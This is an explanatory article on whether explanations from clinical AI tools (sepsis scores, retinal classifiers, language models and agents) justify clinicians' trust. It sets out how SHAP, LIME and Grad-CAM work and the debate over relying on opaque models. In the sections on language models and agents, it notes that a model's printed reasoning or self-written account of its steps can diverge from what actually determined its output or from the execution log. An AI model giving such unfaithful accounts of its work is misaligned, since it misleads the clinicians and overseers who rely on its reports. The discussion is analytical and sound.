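# Explainability as a basis for trust in clinical AI decision support, and its limits

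## What does it mean for a clinical AI tool to explain itself?

In medical artificial intelligence (AI), explainability is the extent to which a person can understand why software gave a particular output about a particular patient. The software discussed here is clinical decision support, which gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations for diagnosis, treatment or monitoring. Many of these programs now attach something that looks like a reason to their output, such as a coloured overlay on a scan or a paragraph of argument. People have long disagreed about whether such reasons entitle a clinician to trust the program, partly because they use the same words for different things.

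There is no agreed definition of explainability in clinical AI. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus on whether clinical AI must be explainable. It also found the terms transparency, intelligibility, interpretability and explicability used for overlapping ideas. By its own definition, a system lacks explainability when neither the patient nor the people caring for the patient can understand the reasons for its decision, because the system itself is beyond their understanding. Such a system is usually called a black box, or an opaque model. An engineer could in principle write out every step of arithmetic in even the largest model, but no one could make sense of the result.

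The US National Institute of Standards and Technology sets out four principles for explainable systems (NIST, 2021). An explainable system gives evidence or reasons for its outputs, puts them in terms its users can understand, correctly describes the process that generated the output, and operates only under the conditions it was designed for and with sufficient confidence in the result. A system can easily give reasons that users understand but that describe the process incorrectly.

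### Four kinds of tool

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals use risk scores to find patients who are developing it. One of the simplest scores, NEWS2, fits on a single chart in the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017). It gives points for six routine measurements and adds two if the patient needs oxygen. For example, a fully alert patient (0 points) on room air might have a breathing rate of 22 a minute (2), an oxygen saturation of 94% (1), a systolic blood pressure of 98 (2), a pulse of 112 (2) and a temperature of 38.4°C (1), for a total of 8. According to *Evaluating risk*, guidance from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), a score of 7 or more suggests a high risk of severe illness or death from sepsis and a score of 5 or 6 a moderate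 one, always subject to clinical judgement. The formula fully explains the score, so a nurse who doubts the 8 can check it by counting the breaths again. If the count is 20, the points for breathing drop to zero and the total to 6.

The Epic Sepsis Model, part of an electronic record system that many US hospitals use, does a similar job with a far less readable calculation. Its first version was a regression with fixed coefficients, in effect a weighted sum of facts about the patient. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the second version, released in November 2022, as a gradient-boosted tree ensemble, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version uses 66 features and issues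 a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and that each health system chooses the score at which an alert appears. Nobody on a ward can redo that calculation, but a model of this type can offer feature scores, which usually come from a separate method and estimate how far each input raised or lowered the result.

An image classifier assigns a picture to a category. IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in April 2018, reads photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and returns a referral decision without a physician's review. Hanhart and Zohar (2026) observe in *When the Algorithm Speaks First* that the clinician then has a decision and an image but no way to check the decision against the image. The typical explanation for a classifier is a heat map, which colours regions of the image by the importance the software assigned to them.

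A doctor might ask a language model whether a patient with failing kidneys can stay on a particular diabetes drug, and receive a paragraph of advice. The model can also cite sources and print its reasoning, which is called a chain of thought if it proceeds step by step before or with the answer. According to Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, fluent answers may contain unsupported or incorrect information and give limited insight into where it came from. The printed reasoning is more output from the same model, and it can persuade a reader without capturing the computation that led to the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) considers this danger especially serious in high-stakes settings.

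An agent is a language-model system that chooses and carries out a series of steps. An agent asked about a patient's fever might search the record for culture results, look up allergies, run a kidney-function calculator and draft an antibiotic order for a doctor to sign. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a model that interprets a scan with an agent that may also retrieve the patient's records and the relevant guidance, call on other models to outline a lesion, and combine the results. The review provisionally included 557 studies, but most used public benchmarks, simulations or old data, so there is still little evidence from routine care.

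Explaining an agent also involves explaining a sequence of steps rather than a single prediction. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) represents an ordinary prediction as y = f(x), and its explanation relates the output y to parts of the input x. An agent's run is a sequence of states, actions and observations, and a mistake can occur anywhere in it. For example, an agent might draft a prescription for an antibiotic that suits the kidney result it retrieved, but that result is a month old. The right explanation in this case is the execution trace, a log of each tool call with its inputs and results, kept by the software around the agent. The agent's own written account of its steps can differ from that log.

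### Faithful, plausible and checkable

NEWS2 is an interpretable model, meaning it is simple enough for a reader to follow its full calculation. Heat maps and feature scores are post-hoc explanations, meaning accounts produced afterward of why an opaque model gave its output. A post-hoc explanation may come from a separate method or from the model itself, as when a language model justifies an answer it has already given.

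Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties of explanations that researchers often conflate. An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it correctly reports what determined the output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Their example is a system with an extra component that writes explanations, trained on explanations that people wrote. The component learns to produce what people would say, but nothing in its training ties its sentences to how the model works. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility so that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model was correct.

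It follows that nobody can establish faithfulness by reading an explanation and finding it sensible. Nor will it do to show that the explanation helps people. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to accept the answers with the nicer-looking highlights, and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works. An experimenter who measured only the users' performance would pronounce the explanations a success. (They would be a success, for that purpose.)

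Jacovi and Goldberg also think that strict faithfulness is probably impossible for complex models, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or group of inputs. They add that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other. This is easy to test for NEWS2 because anyone can redo the sum. For opaque models, researchers have only indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and the results vary by model and task.

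A third property, checkability, matters more on a ward. An explanation is checkable if a named person can test it against the record, a source or a calculation in the time available. Any nurse with a watch can check "breathing rate 26", but nobody can check "the overall pattern is concerning". Checkability depends as much on the available evidence as on the wording. Hanhart and Zohar recount an ethnographic study by Lebovitz and colleagues of three radiology departments using AI tools. With chest CT, the radiologists could question a mark the software had placed on the image by scrolling through adjacent slices, changing the contrast and comparing earlier scans. With a single hand X-ray, they had almost none of these options, and their questioning broke down.

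An explanation can be checkable without being faithful, that is, without describing what produced the output. Suppose a tool recommends urgent review of a patient for possible sepsis and gives a breathing rate of 26 as its reason. The nurse counts and gets 26. The reason also supports the advice, because a rate of 25 or more scores 3 points on NEWS2, and NICE asks for a high-priority review whenever a single measurement scores 3. But the breathing rate had no effect on the output. The tool made the recommendation because a doctor who already suspected an infection had ordered blood cultures an hour earlier. Deleting that order from a copy of the record removes the recommendation, while changing the breathing rate to 16 does not. The nurse has confirmed a true and relevant reason but has not learned why the tool made the recommendation, so she cannot tell that it would miss another patient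 who breathes just as fast but whom nobody yet suspects of having an infection.

The case is invented but not far-fetched, because the inputs to Epic's second version include procedures and medication administration, which reflect what staff have already decided to do. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the general point that even an objectively correct explanation is unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion through different reasoning. Conversely, a complete printout of the tree ensemble's arithmetic would be perfectly faithful but useless to a doctor with ten minutes.

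### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is an attitude that can be measured through questionnaires or preferences. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with dermatologists, uses a definition from the researchers Lee and See, who describe trust as roughly the expectation that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a survey of 57 acute-care clinicians, 45 reported that understanding an AI tool's outputs increases trust, and the same number were concerned about overreliance. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) had physicians compare the reasoning traces of a model working as an agent with those of a non-agentic version,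 and they favoured the agent's trace in about 84% of cases. Because this finding is about the physicians' preferences, it would hold even if the traces did not reflect how the model reached its answers.

Trustworthiness is a property of the tool. A tool is trustworthy if it performs well enough, for the patients and purpose at hand, to deserve a user's trust. Hanhart and Zohar report Hatherley's objection that software can be reliable but never trustworthy, because it holds no commitments and so cannot betray anyone. Their own view, which they take from Ferrario and colleagues, is that trusting an algorithm means relying on it while checking it less. *Between map and maze* questions whether a user's trust can be separated so clearly from a system's reliability in practice, since what counts as trustworthy varies with the people and institutions involved. Much of this disagreement is about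 words, but there is evidence that a tool's performance varies between institutions. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version of Epic's model in four US health systems. It measured how well the model's scores separated patients who developed sepsis from those who did not, using AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, so the same software deserved more confidence in some places than in others.

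Appropriate reliance is the behaviour of following a system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, identifies two ways this can fail: automation bias (following a machine's advice when other evidence shows it to be wrong) and systematic dismissal. Findings by Tuttle and colleagues suggest how hard it is to avoid both. In their three-hospital network, an alert threshold of 25 on the Epic score would have flagged 62% of the hospital stays in which sepsis developed, with about six false alerts for every true one. A clinician relying on that tool appropriately would have to dismiss most of its alerts and still act on the correct ones.

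More trust is therefore an improvement only when the advice is good. In *Authors’ Reply*, Bae, Zhang and colleagues (2026) concede that their own decision-support system’s empathic explanations could make accurate advice easier to accept and inaccurate advice harder to reject, and that their study did not test for appropriate reliance.

### Who wants an explanation, and for what

Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2020) wrote in the draft of the NIST principles that no single explanation suits everyone. A clinician at the bedside has minutes to decide and needs a reason that applies to this patient and that they can check quickly. The patient may need to know enough to consent. Blackman and Veerapen find that writers disagree about whether consent requires understanding how the tool works or only its likely benefits and harms.

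A developer looking for faults has a different interest, and would care a great deal about the blood-culture order in the example above. For developers, a plausible but unfaithful explanation is worse than none, because it sends them to repair the wrong part. Regulators must consider everyone a device may affect. *CDRH Issues Guiding Principles for Transparency of Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* announces principles, published jointly by the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts, that call for information to reach health care providers, patients and payors. After a patient has come to harm, an investigator needs a log recorded at the time, rather than a persuasive explanation generated later, to reconstruct what the software received, did and displayed, and must then ask whether the clinician was right to act on it.

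These needs fall under two questions. The first is whether this recommendation is right for this patient, which a clinician can often answer from the record, the guideline and the patient, without knowing how the software works. The second is whether the system reached the recommendation in a way that will hold for the next patient. Hanhart and Zohar explain that this second question matters so much with software because a radiologist's misses are mostly unrelated to one another, while a model's misses fall on whole groups of patients, in every hospital that runs it. In the sepsis example, counting the patient's breaths settles whether she needs a doctor, but it doesn't show whether the system will be right about the man down the corridor.

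## Must clinicians understand a tool before they can justifiably rely on it?

Doctors and philosophers disagree about whether a clinician may rely on software without understanding how it works. The publications Blackman and Veerapen reviewed span six years and show no trend toward either side. Two positions dominate the debate. Luciano Floridi and colleagues proposed adding explicability, as a fifth principle of medical ethics for AI, to the traditional four (autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice). The philosopher Alex John London argued that accuracy matters more than explicability.

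The two sides often argue about different things, because a clinician might want several kinds of knowledge about a tool. She might want to know why it gave a particular output for a particular patient. She might want to know how the tool works more generally, such as what data it uses, which patients its makers trained it on and where it tends to fail. Or she might want only test results that show how often it is right. An argument that clinicians need one of these doesn't necessarily show that they need the others.

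### Justifying a decision

A doctor who treats a patient on a tool's advice should be able to say why she did so. Many writers conclude that the tool must explain itself. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A clinician must be able to justify her decisions about a patient.
2. She can justify acting on a tool's output only if she knows why the tool gave it.
3. Nobody at the bedside can know why a black box gave its output.
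4. So clinicians should not act on the outputs of black boxes.

The argument is valid, and premises 1 and 3 are hard to deny, so its soundness depends on premise 2. That premise is true on one meaning of "justify". In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), London quotes the computer scientist William Swartout, who says a justification shows that a system's actions are reasonable given the principles of its field. For a sepsis tool, this means showing how the advice follows from what medicine knows about infection. But doctors also justify decisions in other ways. A doctor who prescribes penicillin after a positive throat swab can point to the test's record of accuracy without knowing its chemistry. Blackman and Veerapen compare black boxes to clinical guidelines, which doctors consult even though about half of the recommendations rest on expert opinion alone.

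Premise 2 is more plausible when the doctor and the tool disagree. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) claim in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* that explanations make it possible to resolve such disagreements, whichever side is wrong. Herrmann and colleagues, whom Blackman and Veerapen quote, go further and say that a doctor can have no rational way to resolve a disagreement with a black box.

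Clinicians do not always need to understand a tool before they can justifiably rely on it. Suppose a doctor thinks her patient has a 20% chance of sepsis, or odds of 1 to 4. A tool then flags the patient, and tests have shown that it flags 90% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without. A flag is therefore nine times as likely if the patient has sepsis, so the odds rise to 9 to 4, a chance of about 69%. The doctor can rationally revise her estimate this way without knowing why the tool flagged the patient.

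However, this calculation assumes that the tool detected something she had not already considered. Suppose instead that it flags every patient for whom a doctor has ordered blood cultures, and nobody else. If doctors order cultures for 90% of septic patients and 10% of the others, the tool will have the same test results as before. But this doctor ordered the cultures herself, and her 20% estimate already includes her reasons for ordering them, so the flag adds no information and the chance is still 20%. She could not detect this difference from any accuracy figure for the tool alone. To combine the tool's advice with her own judgement, she has to know what the flag was based on, or at least that the tool uses doctors' orders as evidence.

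### Catching errors

Another argument for explanations is that clinicians need them to spot mistakes. The standard example is a model that treated asthma as lowering risk for patients with pneumonia. Asthmatic patients in its data had done well because hospitals gave them aggressive intensive care. A doctor who saw that the model counted asthma as protective would have objected immediately.

London replies, in a passage that Blackman and Veerapen quote, that the model was wrong only if it was meant to predict risk independently of current medical practice. Its data reflected the chance of death under standard care. Given more information about treatment, he says, even a simple system would learn that asthma is very dangerous without intensive care. London may be right that the model made no error, but that would not help an asthmatic patient whom a hospital sent home because of a low score.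 The doctor needed to know that the score assumed the usual intensive care. The manufacturer could have stated that once, for all patients, without explaining any individual score.

The argument also assumes that clinicians who see an explanation will notice when the output is wrong. Experiments can test this assumption, and Blackman and Veerapen cite one in which clinicians struggled to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones.

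### What patients need to know

For consent to be valid, patients must understand what they are agreeing to. Amann and colleagues infer from this that doctors must explain the processes and algorithms behind an AI recommendation to each patient. This follows only if patients cannot understand a treatment without understanding how the recommendation came about.

Opponents answer that consent has only ever required knowledge of risks and benefits. Patients can consent to lithium although nobody can fully explain why it works. Blackman and Veerapen add diagnoses of exclusion, which a doctor reaches by ruling out alternatives, without knowing specifically how the assumed disease works. These comparisons show that patients need not understand the biology, but not that they can do without an account of the decision, because a doctor who makes a diagnosis of exclusion can still tell the patient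 what she ruled out and how.

Blackman and Veerapen's other argument is better. They say that a clinician who uses the tool alongside other knowledge can give the patient her own reasons. If she has nothing else to go on, she could not assess the tool's explanation anyway and would be relying on the tool's track record, as she would with a black box. The weak point is the claim that she could not assess the explanation, because a doctor with no opinion about the right treatment could still see that it cites a kidney result from before the patient's transplant.

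Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, start from the questions patients are likely to ask. They take from the philosopher John Passmore the idea that an explanation has to address whatever puzzles the person asking. Someone who asks why Jones died learns nothing from the answer that all men are mortal. Ploug and Holm describe three kinds of puzzlement that may follow a serious diagnosis:

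- **Certainty.** A patient about to make a major decision wants to know how sure the diagnosis is. The doctor has to say how accurate the tool is and why she followed its advice or did not.
- **Surprise.** A patient expected a different diagnosis, perhaps because a neighbour with the same symptoms has one. He needs to hear why the evidence favours this disease over that one.
- **Suspicion.** A patient thinks something is wrong with the process, for example that the company behind the tool has a conflict of interest. Information about who developed the tool and how they tested it may help, but he may really want to contest the result, which could require a second opinion.

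Ploug and Holm overstate the problem when they argue that current methods answer these questions poorly, partly because most of them describe the system in general and not the individual case. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, point out that SHAP, a common method, scores features for each individual case. But the point about surprise still holds, since a list of the features that raised the score for one disease does not show why the doctor should reject another. The doctor may also simplify the tool's explanation for the patient, when that explanation is already a simplification of the model.

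### Answering for harm

When a patient is harmed, the clinician who used decision support often has to answer for it. Herrmann and colleagues ask how anyone can hold clinicians responsible without giving them the means to judge the advice. Amann and colleagues fear that doctors will practise defensively, following the tool's advice because they could be blamed for departing from it.

Both worries assume that a person can only be responsible for relying on something if she understands how it works. Durán and Jongsma, whom Blackman and Veerapen also quote, deny this, saying that doctors are responsible for their use of MRI scanners without fully understanding them. Blackman and Veerapen reject the example because the radiologists who interpret the scans do understand the physics. They prefer to ask whether the clinician made her decision reasonably, since a good decision can still turn out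 badly. On this view, a doctor has a defence if she followed a well-tested tool, confirmed that her patient resembled the people in the tests, and looked for signs that contradicted the tool's output. She can do this without an explanation of the output.

Yoon and colleagues propose a comparison that favours the other side. In two cases, the same faulty reasoning by a tool harms a patient, and the cases differ only in how interpretable the tool is. If we would blame the doctor more in one case, then interpretability matters to accountability. We probably would, because a doctor who followed advice when the reason on the screen plainly contradicted the chart has less of an excuse than one who saw only a score. But although an explanation gives a clinician more to answer for, it does not follow that she cannot be responsible without one.

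### London's argument from unexplained treatments

London's argument also has two premises:

1. Doctors may use a treatment without knowing how it works, if rigorous testing shows that it does.
2. A black-box tool with demonstrated accuracy resembles such a treatment in every way that matters.
3. So clinicians may use the tool without knowing how it works.

London defends the first premise with cases in which a convincing explanation misled doctors. For example, surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make recurrence less likely. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. He concludes that empirical testing is often more reliable than the theories offered to explain its results.

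Most critics dispute the second premise. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) argues that opacity is a problem when it makes it harder to ensure that a model works in new settings or for clinicians and machines to make good decisions together. In a passage that Blackman and Veerapen quote, he says that doctors can often apply the results of a drug trial in ordinary practice, while a model may fail in another hospital in the same city. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor.

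Blackman and Veerapen reply that such failures come from the quality of the model and its training data, and that a clinician can compare her patient with the people in that data. This works for age or ethnicity, but it would not have revealed the poor lighting in Thailand, which was discovered only by trying the tool in the clinic. An explanation would not have fixed the lighting either. Drugs also differ less from these tools than Grote suggests, since, as Cinà and colleagues note, drug trials often have unrepresentative populations and do not always produce knowledge that generalises. The objection shows that a hospital needs evidence from its own wards.

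A second objection concerns who decides whether the evidence applies to a patient. A trial may show that lithium helps people with bipolar disorder, but the doctor decides whether her patient is one of them and whether his failing kidneys rule it out. She knows the factors in that decision even though she does not know how lithium works. A diagnostic tool's output is itself a judgement about the patient, so the tool is more like a laboratory test than a drug. London could accept this, because doctors also use tests they cannot explain. But a typical blood test measures one known substance, whereas a risk model may combine dozens of facts, including some the doctor has already weighed.

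The third objection is that a clinician who knows a tool is right about 95 patients in 100 still cannot tell which five it is wrong about. Drugs also fail some patients, but a doctor can often see this and change the treatment. If a blood pressure tablet does not work, the next few readings will show it. But if a tool wrongly clears a patient of sepsis, clinicians may not reassess the patient in time.

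An explanation might help clinicians find the cases where a tool is wrong, but so might a warning. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi argued in a 2020 talk that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because of the population its developers trained it on. A tool could display a warning that its training data included few patients like the current one, without explaining its output.

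London concludes only that clinicians may rely on a proven tool. Bjerring and Busch go further in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, arguing that if AI systems come to surpass practitioners in accuracy and reliability, practitioners will have a prima facie duty to align their verdicts with the systems'. They see a tension between this duty and the ideal of patient-centred medicine. Even a perfectly accurate diagnosis does not establish whether a patient would rather live with a symptom than with the side effects of treating it.

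### Whether explanations provide understanding

All the arguments for a requirement assume that an explanation would give the clinician the understanding she lacks. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue that post-hoc explanations do not provide it. In a typical method, they explain, a second algorithm fits a simple function to the black box's predictions, not to the original data, and often only for cases close to the one in question. The function cannot match the black box perfectly, because the two would then be identical.

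A simple function that approximates a black box may not show what the black box's outputs depended on. For instance, if fast breathing and blood-culture orders usually occur together, the function might use the breathing rate to reproduce outputs that depended on the orders. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", because users think they understand the black box better when they do not. They add that changing a few pixels in an image can produce a very different explanation.

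For the same reason, they doubt that post-hoc explanations help assign responsibility after an error. An investigator who relies on an approximation may look in the wrong place, and many systems have several opaque components, each of which would need its own partial explanation.

One reply is that all explanations simplify. Holm, whom Blackman and Veerapen quote, points to the ideal gas law, which describes no real gas exactly but still helps people understand how gases behave. However, physicists know when the law fails, while a clinician usually cannot tell whether a simplified explanation of a tool's output holds for a particular patient.

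Because Babic and colleagues do not direct their main criticism at interpretable models, one could accept everything they say and conclude that hospitals should use only such models, as Cynthia Rudin argues for high-stakes decisions. Whether this would reduce accuracy is a separate dispute. Babic and colleagues instead conclude that regulators should care less about explanations and more about how a device performs in the hands of its intended users. They compare medical AI to a prescription drug, which doctors trust because others have scrutinised it. But they also reported in 2021 that most AI devices had reached the US market by a route that does not usually require a clinical trial, so anyone who wants reliability to replace explanation has to show that the evidence of reliability exists.

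Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, also want clinicians to base their reliance on validation. According to Cinà and colleagues, they argue that explanation methods can be useful for studying a model's general behaviour but not for making decisions about an individual, because users too often cannot tell whether the explanation of a single case is sensible and fall back on unsupported intuition.

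Cinà and colleagues answer that this applies mostly to images. If a heat map highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the model recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. But each input in a health record has a clear meaning, so if an explanation singles out glucose and body mass index, a doctor can consider whether the output makes sense. They add that a doctor may reasonably distrust a prediction if the explanation marks a laboratory result as harmless when she finds it worrying.

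This reply only partly succeeds. Like the nurse who counted the breaths, the doctor can confirm the fact given as the reason, but not that it determined the prediction. An unfaithful explanation may also lead her to reject a good prediction by making it seem that the model treated a laboratory result as harmless when it did not.

### The comparison with a colleague

Some writers see a double standard in requiring clinicians to understand a tool before relying on it. Doctors act on colleagues' opinions every day without knowing what happened in their brains, and a colleague may also find reasons for a judgment only after making it. A radiologist may recognise a tumour at a glance and only then notice the ragged edge that she mentions in her report. If doctors can rely on her judgment, it seems unfair to hold software with a better record to a higher standard.

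One difference between a radiologist and software is that a doctor can question the radiologist. He can ask whether a shadow might be an old scar, and she can look again, compare an earlier scan or admit that she is unsure. To offer something similar with software, Babic and colleagues suggest letting users change the inputs and see how the output changes, which is how the role of the blood-culture order was discovered in the sepsis example. This tests the model itself rather than a post-hoc approximation of it, but it shows only how the model behaves, not whether it is right. A language model can also answer questions in full sentences, though its answers may be as unfaithful as its printed reasoning.

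The other difference is responsibility. The radiologist can lose her licence, which gives her a reason to be careful, though she also has better ones. Software faces no such penalty, so responsibility falls on the people who built it, bought it or acted on its advice. Even a complete and faithful explanation of an error does not settle who should have prevented it.

### What the arguments call for

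If London's argument is sound, evidence that a tool is reliable is enough to justify relying on it. The objection about transfer adds that this evidence must come from the place where clinicians will use the tool. The arguments from consent and accountability mostly show a need for information about the tool, including its risks, its limits and the people on whom its makers tested it. The asthma case and the problem of the exceptional patient mostly show the same need, although a checkable explanation might also help there.

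The need for an explanation of the particular decision is narrower. It arises when a doctor has to combine the tool's advice with what she already believes, or when a patient wants to know why he has one disease and not another. That need remains despite the arguments of Babic and colleagues and of Ghassemi and colleagues, but those arguments give reason to doubt that a post-hoc explanation will meet it.

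Babic and colleagues also consider a hospital that has too few dialysis machines and uses predictions of kidney damage to decide who gets one. They think fairness requires clear reasons and procedures, set out in advance, so they would use an interpretable model from the start, even if it were less accurate.

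## Do heat maps and feature scores show what a prediction rested on?

Most of the explanations tested on clinicians come from a few post-hoc methods. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 evaluations of clinical decision support. Over 80% used methods such as SHAP, which scores the inputs to a prediction, and Grad-CAM, which draws heat maps. A draft European rule on medicines manufacturing also names SHAP and a related method, LIME. A doctor who sees "lactate: +23" beside a risk score will naturally assume that the software relied on lactate to that extent, but whether she is right depends on how the method calculated the 23.

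### How SHAP divides up a prediction

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction among the model's inputs. It does this using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

Suppose a model estimates the risk of sepsis from a patient's age and blood lactate, which often rises in severe infection. The predicted risk is 10% with neither fact known, 30% with lactate only, 14% with age only and 40% with both. Lactate's share of the 30-point rise depends on which fact is added first. Lactate adds 20 points if it comes first (from 10% to 30%) and 26 if it comes second (from 14% to 40%). SHAP gives lactate the average of the two, (20 + 26)/2 = 23. Age adds 4 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so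 its score is 7, and the two scores sum to the full 30 points.

The general formula for the score φ of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the size of that set, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i, which is always a half when there are two inputs. The second bracket is the change in the expected prediction when i is added to S.

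Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three conditions. The scores must sum to the prediction, an absent input must score zero, and an input's score must not fall when a change to the model makes that input contribute more.

The formula is hard to apply to a real tool. The 66 features of Epic's sepsis model form about 74 billion billion sets, so a program has to estimate the scores or use a shortcut suited to the type of model. Most models also can't run with an input missing, so to calculate v(S), the program fills the gaps with values from other patients and averages the resulting predictions.

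### How LIME and Grad-CAM work

LIME produces the kind of simple approximation that Babic and colleagues criticised. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the steps:

1. The program divides the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a note or patches of an image.
2. It makes many copies of the case with random parts removed, for instance by greying out patches, and runs the model on each copy.
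3. It gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
4. It fits a weighted sum of a few parts to the model's outputs on these copies. The weights in that sum are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that this method cannot explain some behaviour. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, no list of patches can explain the label, since the tint covers the whole image. The weighted sum may also fit the model poorly, even for inputs close to the case being explained. They suggest measuring the fit and showing the user the result.

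Grad-CAM works on convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of filters. The last of these layers produces a stack of small grids, called feature maps, and each records how strongly some pattern appears in each part of the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, calculate how much the score for a diagnosis would change with a small change in each cell of a grid. They average these changes over the grid to get its weight, α. The heat map is then:

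heat map = ReLU( Σ αₖ Aᵏ )

where Aᵏ is the k-th grid and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Suppose there are two grids, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where they read 4 and 5 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 1, so it lights up. A cell where they read 1 and 5 gets −0.5 and stays dark. The software stretches the result over the original image, which is why these heat maps look blurred. In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, the whole map had only 14 × 14 cells.

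### What a feature score leaves out

The 23 points for lactate describe how much it contributed to the model's prediction, not whether it is making her ill. Lactate is mostly a sign of the illness, so a drug that lowered it would not necessarily lower her risk.

Feature scores also do not show that the model is right to use lactate this way. In the pneumonia model, asthma would correctly get a negative score, but a reader could not tell from the score that intensive care was the reason.

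The scores also do not show what would change the prediction. The model gives 14% when lactate is unknown, and it might give 8% to a patient of the same age whose lactate is normal, since a normal result is itself reassuring. Neither figure matches the 17% a doctor would get by subtracting the raised lactate's 23 points from 40%. To find out what the model would predict with a normal lactate, she would have to enter one and run the model again.

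### Why methods disagree

Suppose a second program explains the same 40% prediction by removing one input at a time. Without lactate the risk falls from 40% to 14%, so lactate scores 26. Without age it falls to 30%, so age scores 10. Like LIME, a third program fits a weighted sum to all four predictions. If each missing input halves a prediction's weight in the fit, lactate scores 24 and age scores 8.

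| Method | Lactate | Age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one input at a time | 26 | 10 | 36 |
| LIME-style fit | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| SHAP | 23 | 7 | 30 |

Each program has calculated its scores correctly, but the methods treat the combined effect of lactate and age differently. Lactate alone adds 20 points and age alone adds 4, but together they add 30. SHAP splits the extra 6 points evenly between the two inputs, while removal counts all 6 toward each. The LIME-style scores depend on how quickly the weights fall. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's designers chose its weights by rule of thumb, so its scores don't necessarily match Shapley values or add up to the prediction.

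All three programs ranked lactate first, but the choice of method can also determine whether an input appears in the explanation at all. For example, a simplified version of the sepsis tool that relied on blood-culture orders might predict a risk of 50% for patients with an order and 10% for those without, ignoring breathing rate. Half the patients have an order, so the average predicted risk is 30%, and a patient with an order is 20 points above it. Suppose the patients with orders in the hospital's records are exactly the ones who breathe fast.

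Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the tool's average output for patients who match this one on the known inputs. If the only known input is her fast breathing, all the matching patients have orders, so the expected output is 50%. SHAP therefore gives 10 points to the order and 10 to her breathing rate, which the tool never used. To save computation, a program can instead assume that the inputs vary independently and fill in the missing order at random. The order then gets all 20 points.

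The second answer is better here, but the assumption requires the program to run the model on combinations that never occur, such as a patient who breathes fast and has no order. Nobody has checked how the model behaves on those. A clinician who saw both explanations could not tell which one described the tool.

### Randomising the model

Researchers can test an explanation method on a model whose workings they already know. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers of product reviews that used at most ten words per review, and their explanation method, LIME, found more than 90% of the words that mattered. This is good evidence for LIME on simple models, but nobody has a list of the features that matter in the models that most need explaining.

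There is usually no correct heat map to compare with one from a large network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map that explains a trained model should at least change if the training is destroyed. In one test, they replaced the model's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time starting from the output, and redrew the map after each layer. In the other, they shuffled the labels on the training images, trained a new model until it had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a model trained on the correct labels.

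Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which produces much sharper images, failed. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines the two methods. Their maps hardly changed when the weights became random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in any picture and needs no training.

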